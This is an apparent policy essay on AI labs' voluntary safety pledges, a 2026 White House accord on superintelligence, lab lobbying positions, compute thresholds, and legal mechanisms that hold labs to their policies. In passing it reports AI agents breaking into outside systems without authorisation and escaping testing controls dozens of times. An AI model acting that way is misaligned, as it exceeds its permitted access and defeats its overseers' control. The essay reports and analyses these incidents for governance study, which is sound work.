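The Seoul summit pledge to publish a safety framework added nothing for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had all published theirs before the summit. The South Korean company Naver and the American start-up Magic, which joined the pledge later, published theirs during 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published theirs in early February 2025, just before the deadline. It's hard to explain that timing without the pledge, although some of these companies might have published a framework eventually.

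xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which applied to unspecified future models. It promised a finished version within three months, missed that date too, and published one in August. Nvidia, another late signatory, completes the list of twelve companies whose policies METR compared in December 2025. That leaves eight of the twenty signatories without a policy on METR's list:

- IBM and Inflection, from the United States
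- Mistral, from France
- Samsung, from South Korea
- the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates
- Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, from China

Some of them may have published safety documents that METR didn't count as frontier policies.

The Seoul text covers development as well as deployment, but four of the twelve policies had no conditions for halting development. The pledge therefore seems to have been more effective at getting companies to publish policies than at getting them to accept its hardest clause.

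### What the 2026 accord adds

In September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six company leaders: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the fullest account of the text, describes "four layers of controls and audits" that each company must put in place.

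The text had no deadlines. The White House announced some on December 3, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
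| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the teams, receive the auditors' reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

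All four layers are mutual commitments, as is a further promise to meet regularly and agree on standards as models improve. The sentence on legislation, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", binds nobody, but the signatories added that they would carry out the four steps whether or not a law required them.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised to before. Testing models for help with weapons and cyberattacks goes back at least to the 2023 pledge. The clause on hacking is newer, and followed a series of incidents. Mascellino reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta had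 disclosed incidents of their own. Read literally, the clause commits a company to "ensure" a result, so one more such incident would breach it, however hard the company had tried to prevent it.

The outside auditor is probably the most important addition, but its effect will differ among signatories. Anthropic had announced its embedded evaluators before the accord, and OpenAI's November agreements with assessors may have resulted as much from Altman's promise to match Anthropic as from the accord. If Meta, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and Nvidia hire auditors for this work just before the deadline, as several companies published frameworks just before the Paris summit, that would be better evidence that the accord changed what signatories do.

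The December dates matter because a promise with no date is almost impossible to break. A company without an auditor in October can say it is still looking for one, but if it still has none in January, it has missed a public deadline. The dates matter less for the board committee, because a company that only has to "aim" to hold a meeting can keep its word without holding one.

A company could also meet every deadline with weak controls. The minimum standards are internal, so each company can apparently write its own. The auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company intends its monitoring to catch half of a model's attempts to break into other systems. An auditor who confirms that it catches half would have to report that it works. The published commitments don't require anyone to release the auditor's findings, although Wang and colleagues had recommended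 that future pledges be publicly verifiable.

According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord and circulated the draft. The accord probably burdens Meta at least as much as it does its competitors, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already gone further with outside evaluators. But all the signatories might gain if the accord makes a stricter law less likely. Basu described it as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures. If Congress would otherwise have passed binding rules, the accord could leave the labs less restrained overall, even though each of its clauses adds some restraint. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it only a start.

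Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Both companies had signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges. The accord's four layers place no duty on either company.

### Two programmes with better data

Researchers know more about voluntary pledges in polluting industries, because American factories must report many of their toxic emissions to the government whether or not they have joined a voluntary programme. Researchers can therefore compare the emissions of members and non-members over time.

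The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's main trade association had to adopt codes of good practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In its first years, the programme required no outside audits and had no explicit penalties for members who ignored the codes.

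Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using emissions data from 1987 to 1996. They found that companies that polluted more for their size and type of business were more likely to be members. They found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster, and if anything, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox thought that some companies had joined for the programme's good name and then done little, which is easy when nobody checks on members or punishes them.

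ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. To get a certificate, a factory must have an outside auditor confirm that it has a suitable management system, and it can lose the certificate later. The standard doesn't set a limit on pollution, and factories don't have to publish their audits. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash called this a "weak sword" in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), but they found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. They studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the government regulated as major sources of air pollution. The result held when they allowed for each facility's earlier emissions and record of obeying the law, and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification.

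The audits may well have made the difference, but two studies of different programmes can't isolate their effect, because the programmes also differed in other ways. The trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership, whereas factories chose ISO 14001 one at a time, and some had customers who insisted on it.

The 2023 pledge looks more like early Responsible Care, since it had neither auditors nor penalties. The accord is closer to ISO 14001. Both rely on outsiders to check a system of controls, and neither sets a limit on the harm itself. But an ISO auditor applies a standard the factory didn't write, and the factory can lose its certificate. The accord so far has neither a common standard nor a certificate. The companies could write a standard at the regular meetings they have promised to hold.

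AI also has no equivalent of the government's emissions data, which King and Lenox used to study Responsible Care. Researchers may never be able to do a similar study of the accord unless signatories and non-signatories have to report incidents in the same way.

### Why a pledge in a race may need a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), by The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues, uses a mathematical model to study pledges between competing AI developers. The developers race for a large prize, and each can either take precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and risk a disaster that destroys its gains. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy is doing best.

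A simplified example with two labs, A and B, and invented numbers shows the problem. The prize is worth 100, and precautions cost a lab 5. If both labs are careful, or neither is, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is careful, the other wins. A winner that skipped precautions has a 30% chance of an accident that makes the prize worthless. The table gives each lab's average gain, with A's first.

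| | B is careful | B skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 45, 45 | −5, 70 |
| A skips precautions | 70, −5 | 35, 35 |

The labs here face a prisoner's dilemma only when the chance of an accident is between 10% and 55%. In that range, a promise to be careful won't hold without a penalty for breaking it. Below 10%, both labs prefer racing to being careful together. Above 55%, a lab that trusts its rival to be careful would want to be careful too.

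Suppose the labs can sign a pledge that takes effect only if both sign, and that a lab faces a penalty if it signs and then skips its precautions. With a 30% chance of an accident, a penalty above 25 is enough to stop a lab from cheating when its rival is careful. A penalty above 40 makes being careful the better choice even for a lab that expects its rival to cheat. Each lab then gets 45 instead of 35, so both would sign voluntarily, provided someone can enforce the penalty.

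Han and colleagues compared punishing only developers who break a pledge with punishing every developer that takes risks. They found that punishing all risk-takers could suppress innovation that would have benefited society, when the danger was low and speed was valuable. Punishing only pledge-breakers avoided this, because developers who hadn't signed were free to go fast. In the short races they studied, voluntary pledges backed by penalties led to good outcomes for society in every scenario, whether other developers or an institution imposed the penalties.

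Audits and penalties work best together. If an auditor catches half of all cheating, the penalty in the example has to rise from 40 to 80 to have the same average effect. The accord has auditors but no stated penalty, so any penalty for breaking it would have to come from others, such as customers, investors or the president. That penalty would probably be larger if the public learned what the auditors found.

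The model's good results also depend on who signs. If A takes precautions while B stays outside the pledge and skips them, A gets −5. The same worry led Anthropic to give up its promise to pause, and it applies to the accord as long as capable developers in the United States and China haven't signed.

A more basic limitation is that the labs in the example count only their own losses. With a 5% chance of an accident, racing is worth 47.5 to each lab and being careful is worth 45, so neither would want to sign. If the accident would also kill people who have no share in the prize, 5% could be far too high for everyone else. A voluntary pledge can help companies reach an outcome they all prefer, but it gives them no reason to accept more safety than is in their own interest.

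## Whom would the labs' policy proposals constrain?

A law can require more safety than companies would choose for themselves, and labs often tell governments which laws they want. In March 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sent the Trump administration a combined 37 requests for its AI Action Plan, on the count below, and only three would have put a duty on frontier labs. By November 2026, Amodei was proposing five legal duties that would all cover Anthropic, while OpenAI favoured limits that labs would adopt themselves. The evidence suggests that labs have more often protected themselves by asking for fewer rules than by asking for rules that protect them from competitors, which is what critics say they want.

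### What the labs asked for in 2025

The table sorts the labs' requests by who would have to do something or stop doing something. It counts several requests on one subject as a single clause, unless they apply to different parties. Splitting every list into separate items would mostly raise the count for the federal government.

| Who would bear the limit or duty | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
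| The lab alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All frontier labs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Foreign rivals and buyers | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| US states | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Federal government | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 13 | 14 | 10 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all asked the federal government to speed up energy and data-centre projects, use more AI itself, develop tests and standards for models, and share intelligence about threats. OpenAI and Google also wanted worker training, access to training data, easier exports to friendly countries, and diplomacy against foreign AI rules. Google and Anthropic wanted more money for enforcing export controls. Google also asked for research funding and lighter regulation, and Anthropic asked the government to track AI's effects on the economy.

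Many of these requests would bring the labs business. Anthropic (2025), for instance, proposed that the government find every case where federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to the work.

The labs disagreed most about whether federal law should override state AI rules. OpenAI (2025) complained of 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and proposed that companies could choose to share information with the federal government and work with it on testing. In return, they would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed the year before. Google (2025) also wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and asked for a national approach to privacy. Anthropic did not ask for federal law to override state rules.

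Preemption, or overriding state law, restricts the states and leaves the labs freer. Under the six-step method it has a negative bite on the labs, like the antitrust exemption they want for coordinated pacing. OpenAI's bargain would have replaced possible legal duties with a partnership OpenAI called "purely voluntary and optional".

Anthropic proposed the strictest export controls. It wanted the government to stop sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, which the existing controls did not cover. It also wanted to lower the limit on how many advanced chips some other countries could order without review, which was then 1,700, or about $40 million worth. OpenAI wanted to keep China cut off but remove the caps on friendly countries. Google, itself an American cloud provider, warned that the rules put disproportionate burdens on such companies.

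### The three duties on labs

The only duty OpenAI proposed for AI companies was to give "meaningful amounts" of computing power to public universities. OpenAI would have had to contribute too, so the proposed duty was mutual, but it was meant to train a workforce and would not have made any model safer.

Google proposed that if governments imposed obligations on high-risk AI, developers should give their business customers documentation, for example on how they had trained a model. But it said developers should not be responsible when customers or users misused the model. Google also opposed broad disclosure laws and recommended the reports on models that companies already published. Together, these proposals would probably have reduced what the law could require of Google.

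Anthropic's clause was the only one that would have imposed a safety duty on the most advanced developers. Under it, "developers like Anthropic should be required" to test their models for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI posed them. Anthropic wanted the government to get better at judging that evidence first. Anthropic was already running such tests and letting the American and British AI institutes run their own, so a legal requirement would have added little to its burden. The clause's wording makes it "proposed mutual", but it would be "proposed other-binding" if competitors were doing much less testing.

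Anthropic's request for export restrictions on "certain model weights", one of its three in the foreign row, is also hard to classify. The restrictions would keep the weights from foreign buyers, but they could also stop American developers from publishing them. Meta let people download its models, whereas Anthropic sold access and kept its weights secret, so the restrictions could have constrained Meta, a domestic competitor, much more than they constrained Anthropic.

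Google made a similar request about software. It suggested that the government act against "anticompetitive licensing and bundling practices", rely less on insecure "legacy" vendors, and consider requiring different vendors' products to work together. Google sells cloud services to the government and would gain if established suppliers lost government business. This is the clearest case in the three documents of a lab asking for limits on domestic competitors, and it has little to do with the dangers of advanced AI.

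The political climate partly explains why the labs asked for so few duties. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on transparency laws, export controls and data on jobs because these "have felt like all that was possible", though they were not enough. Anthropic did ask for somewhat more after the plan came out. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called for transparency standards for AI development, which would also apply to Anthropic.

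### Amodei's five principles

By November 2026, Amodei wanted much stronger laws. His second essay on pacing sets out five principles for frontier AI legislation, and Lifland (2026) quotes most of them at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Principle | What the law would require | Who would probably bear most of the burden | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess each new frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents | Labs that don't already publish such assessments | Proposed mutual, or other-binding if rivals publish much less |
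| Testing and auditing | Let government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and let the government block dangerous ones | The lab with the most dangerous model | Proposed mutual |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access that employees have | Labs that have not yet done so | Proposed mutual, if coded together with Anthropic's own promise |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones | Labs that rely most on AI for their research | Proposed mutual |
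| Pacing | Block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety | The first lab to reach a threshold | Proposed mutual |

The power to block models would extend to training and internal use. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, thought the second and fifth principles together came close to a licence to train. Amodei also wanted such decisions to follow a defined administrative process, which would limit the government. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supported the power but doubted that any process could avoid contested judgements, given how immature risk assessment is.

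The speed limit is meant to stop AI systems from building their successors without human understanding. Lifland's model predicts it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide ranges, and they assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

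Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own. If it keeps that promise, the law would add 46 to 76 days to its wait, and 60 to 90 days to that of a rival with no waiting period. The rival's added wait is at most 1.3 times Anthropic's, far below the factor of three that would make the clause other-binding.

Who bears the burden could still depend on how the rule is worded. It would cover a model with "significantly greater capabilities", which could mean greater than the lab's own earlier models or greater than the best model anywhere. Under the first reading, every improving lab would have to wait. Under the second, a follower could start using its new model at once while the leader waited, so a leading lab that proposed the rule would be asking to bear the heaviest burden itself. The White House changed the trigger in its 2023 pledges from one of these readings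 to the other.

Amodei had earlier suggested a cap on the computing power that labs use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds based on what models can do, which, as Parekh explained, reward a lab for making its models safer. Lifland still favours the cap. Thresholds could give a commercial advantage to a lab that is better than its rivals at safety, as Anthropic presumably believes it is, because that lab might meet the standard and carry on while the others had to stop. Anthropic would keep this advantage only as long as it continued to meet the standard.

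In the same essay, Amodei makes requests outside the five principles. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he backed three bills intended to restrain China, which are proposed limits on others. Amodei also wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued.

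### OpenAI's common limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt "common limits" on their models, based partly on pretraining loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that under this idea each lab would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

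Such a limit would be self-binding if one lab adopted it alone and mutual if several adopted it together. Until then it is a proposed mutual limit, addressed to labs rather than legislators. Kaplan welcomed the data but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could therefore stay within its limit and still make its model much more capable.

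On November 30, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own. They called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which labs would raise only as safeguards proved effective. Parekh noted that they named no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked for a voluntary partnership in place of state laws. The newer proposal is much more ambitious, but labs could still refuse the limits.

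### How a firm can gain from its own burden

In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a company can profit from something that raises its own costs if it raises its rivals' costs by more. A standard example is a high wage agreed for a whole coal industry, which adds less to the cost of each tonne at a mechanised mine than at competitors that rely on manual labour.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that small AI companies charge $10 for a given amount of use, which just covers their costs, and that a large lab charges the same but has costs of only $6. A new rule adds $2 to the small companies' costs and 50 cents to the large lab's. If the price then rises to $12, the large lab's profit per sale rises from $4 to $5.50, so it gains from the rule unless its sales fall by more than about 27%.

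Safety testing doesn't fit this example perfectly, because a lab pays for it once per model, not each time someone uses the model. Such a cost may leave prices unchanged but cause a small company to give up or never start. The large lab then benefits from having fewer competitors.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, described the politics of such rules the same year in an article about "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also wanted the ban because they profited when their legal competitors had to close for the day.

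Critics of the labs compare safety advocates to the Baptists who supported Prohibition on moral grounds, and the leading companies to the bootleggers who profited from it. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Trent argues that audits and incident reports favour companies with many lawyers and staff, and that a $100 million training run is trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up.

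A company can be both a bootlegger and a Baptist. Amodei may sincerely fear what AI could do and also expect Anthropic to profit from the rules he recommends, so proving his sincerity would not answer the charge of self-interest. But the two motives favour different rules. A lab that mainly wanted protection from competitors would want rules that covered small companies, overrode stricter state laws and protected anyone who complied from lawsuits. A lab that mainly wanted safety would willingly exempt companies with harmless models and accept rules that hurt the leading lab.

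### Exemptions, state bills and money

On these details, Anthropic's record mostly contradicts the charge. Amodei favours exemptions for small companies and cited SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples. Lawfare reported that their duties apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. He opposed the 2025 attempt to override state AI laws without passing a federal one. His position on lawsuits is also costly for a company with many users and a lot of money to lose, and it is nearly the opposite of what Google requested in 2025.

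The exemptions may protect small companies less than they seem to. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that the revenue limits spare them higher compliance costs. A large customer might, for instance, demand the same paperwork from every supplier. Companies too large to be exempt but much smaller than the leaders could also face a heavier burden relative to their revenue. A company with $600 million in revenue would have to comply with a law like SB 53, and a fixed cost of $6 million would take 1% of its revenue, against 0.03% for a company with $20 billion.

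The 2024 fight over SB 1047 is harder to reconcile with the idea that big labs want heavy rules. The bill would have required safety plans and audits for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Roughly this kind of rule should have protected the leaders from small competitors, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic first asked legislators to cut back enforcement before any harm had occurred, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

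California passed the narrower SB 53 a year later, with Anthropic's endorsement. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, dropping provisions on safety and liability. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the law did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in 2026.

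Labs and people linked to them have also funded opposing sides in politics. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation shows less about OpenAI's position than a company donation would. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Trent wrote that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but gave no figures. Such an increase would not show whether Anthropic wants safety or an advantage, since a company could lobby for the same rule for either reason.

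A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked in October 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported Sacks's complaint that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Much of the argument with Sacks was about a single number in the draft. Safety advocates disliked the bill too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Anthropic was offering a compromise he could no longer accept. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because the company was still working out how to turn newer ideas such as pacing into law.

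### Whom would a limit of 10²⁶ operations cover?

Many proposals use the amount of computation in training to decide which models count as frontier models. For the first stage of training, a common estimate multiplies the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about

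6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

If reinforcement learning adds another 10²⁵, the total is 7 × 10²⁵. A law that starts at 10²⁶ would not cover this model, even if it were the most capable in the world. The table compares its developer with two others; all three are invented.

| | Efficient leading lab | Leading lab with bigger runs | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
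| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $20 billion | $50 million |
| Covered above 10²⁶? | No | Yes | No |
| Covered above 10²⁵? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covered above 10²⁵ if revenue is at least $500 million? | Yes | Yes | No |

Anthropic resembles the efficient lab more than most people had assumed. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) added that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov guessed in a comment there that Anthropic's largest models, such as Fable, still used more than 10²⁶.

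If he is right, a law covering any developer that has trained a model above 10²⁶ would cover Anthropic, because it has trained at least one. But if the law's duties applied only to the models above that limit, most of Anthropic's 2026 releases would be exempt.

The leaked draft would have set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that Sacks objected because this was about a hundred times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷, and could help rich labs by burdening small ones. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison. A Claude model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be only five times above Anthropic's proposed threshold, and raising the threshold to 10²⁷ would exempt most of Anthropic's own models. The lower threshold burdens start-ups, but it also burdens Anthropic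 more than the higher one would.

Sacks's worry about the future is harder to dismiss, because as computing gets cheaper, more start-ups will train models above 10²⁵ operations, including models far behind the frontier. Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, since dangerous models could fall below the threshold. If the computation needed for a given capability drops to a third each year, a dangerous model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A fixed threshold would then cover many harmless models and barely cover the dangerous one. Adding a minimum revenue, as in the last row of the table, would exempt the start-ups but also any small company that trained a dangerous model. Limits based on capabilities avoid these problems, but someone has to run the tests and interpret the results.

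### Asking for a law that binds everyone

A lab that wants a law covering itself is doing something different from restraining itself or attacking its rivals. The prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of Anthropic's policy illustrates the difference, using the same numbers.

| What happens | The lab gets | Its rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 2 | 2 |
| The lab pauses alone | 0 | 5 |
| A law makes both pause | 4 | 4 |
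| A law makes only the rival pause | 5 | 0 |

Pausing alone worsens the lab's result by 2, whereas a law that makes both labs pause improves it by 2. The lab can therefore sincerely want the law while refusing to pause without it. It is in much the same position as someone who votes for higher taxes but doesn't send the government extra money, though people sometimes call the lab's stance hypocrisy.

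A law that binds only a lab's rivals serves the lab better than one that binds the lab too, and critics suspect labs of wanting such laws. Legislators seldom pass a law that names one company, so a lab trying to constrain a rival would usually back a rule that applies equally to everyone on paper but burdens the rival far more. To tell such a rule from an even-handed one, a reader has to compare the burdens and ask whether the lab would still support the rule if it were burdened as heavily as its rivals.

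The rivals' reactions are also useful evidence. If they share the lab's fears, a law that binds everyone should raise their own result from 2 to 4 as well. Trent reported that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, all agreed with Amodei's September proposal within hours, which they would have been less likely to do if they had seen it as an attack on their companies. But their agreement doesn't rule out that the leading labs would all gain while companies that haven't caught up lose. The table covers only two labs and leaves those companies out, and their objections deserve more attention than the leaders' approval.

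A lab that asks for a law remains as free as before until the law passes. If a lab would lose $200 million under a bill and gives it a 5% chance of passing, its expected loss is $10 million, plus whatever it spends on lobbying. A lab that expects a strict bill to fail could therefore support it at little risk. The expected loss grows as the bill becomes more likely to pass, so the amendments a lab seeks in the last weeks of negotiation are better evidence of what it wants than its essays are.

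## What makes a self-imposed limit hard to abandon?

A lab can be penalised for secretly abandoning its published policy, but much less stops it from rewriting the policy openly, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own policies, but lets them change those policies and explain afterwards. The EU's AI Act goes further, because companies must reduce serious risks whatever their policies say.

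The mechanisms below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, based mainly on whether anyone outside the lab can force it to act. Ranking them by the size of the penalty would sometimes give a different order.

### Publication, staff and the board

Anyone can criticise a lab for weakening a published policy and cite the text as evidence, but the only penalty is a worse reputation. A change log saves critics from having to keep the old version. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy by the day it takes effect and to record the differences. In the July 2026 entry, for example, it discloses that it now has to show its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

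Staff can notice breaches that outsiders can't see, and Anthropic's employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. At least one executive who receives these reports must not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets an update every quarter. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. But the reporting channel is for breaches, so an employee who objects to a change that the board has properly approved would have to protest or resign.

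SB 53 gives some of these protections legal force. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. These rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a missing safeguard would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Late amendments removed protection for contractors, according to a California Legislature analysis.

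Anthropic's board must approve any change to the scaling policy, but it only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. The trust does approve the choice of outside reviewers and can demand a review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share-offering document that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which is supposed to check them.

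### Outside reviewers and contracts

Reviewers can act on confidential evidence, but their main sanction is an embarrassing report. Anthropic must have a Risk Report reviewed if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. It may publish its criticisms without the confidential details, but it can't block a model. Anthropic could also drop a safeguard by the correct procedure and still pass the separate yearly check of whether it followed its procedures.

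A published policy is not usually a contract, since the public gives nothing in return for it. But a customer or lender can have a safeguard written into its own agreement with the lab. The lab can't change that term alone, and if it removes the safeguard, the other party can sue for its losses or cancel. Losing a customer that pays $300 million a year would be a serious penalty. However, the customer might accept a discount instead of enforcing the term, because the contract protects the customer's interests and not the public's.

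A contract can weaken a legal duty. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

### When a safety promise becomes a false statement

Consumer-protection law forbids deceptive business practices, so a company can be held to a policy that no law required it to write. The Federal Trade Commission has long enforced companies' privacy policies this way. In 2004 it settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company had promised not to share customers' data, then rewrote its policy and shared data it had already collected. The commission treated it as unfair to apply the new policy to the old data. A similar case against a lab that dropped a safeguard from its next model would be harder, because there is no obvious equivalent of the data that customers had already handed over.

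California is testing how far this kind of law reaches. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and admitted that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

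*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. California's unfair competition law also allows the state to seek up to $2,500 per violation. If a statement misled a million people and a court counted each person as one violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

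Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, and they can't collect the civil penalties. Much of their evidence comes from the labs themselves, so a lab can face lawsuits over its warnings as well as its reassurances. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

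### What Anthropic's listing changes

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares, it had to decide how frankly to describe the dangers of its technology. The State of AI, a website, argued that a frank account would give plaintiffs and short sellers material to use against the company, and that its own alignment science lead would publicly contradict a mild one. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose existential risks. Mowshowitz still thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

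Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) falls under the Securities Act of 1933. If such a document contains a materially false or misleading statement, buyers of the newly registered shares can sue the company without proving intent to deceive. SB 53 is more lenient because it exempts false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Anthropic's later public statements, including new versions of its scaling policy, fall under a broader fraud rule that requires investors to show the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it.

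Suppose a company sells 500 million shares at $80, and the price falls to $70 when investors learn that a safeguard described in the filing never worked. The buyers could claim up to $5 billion, minus any part of the fall the company can attribute to other causes.

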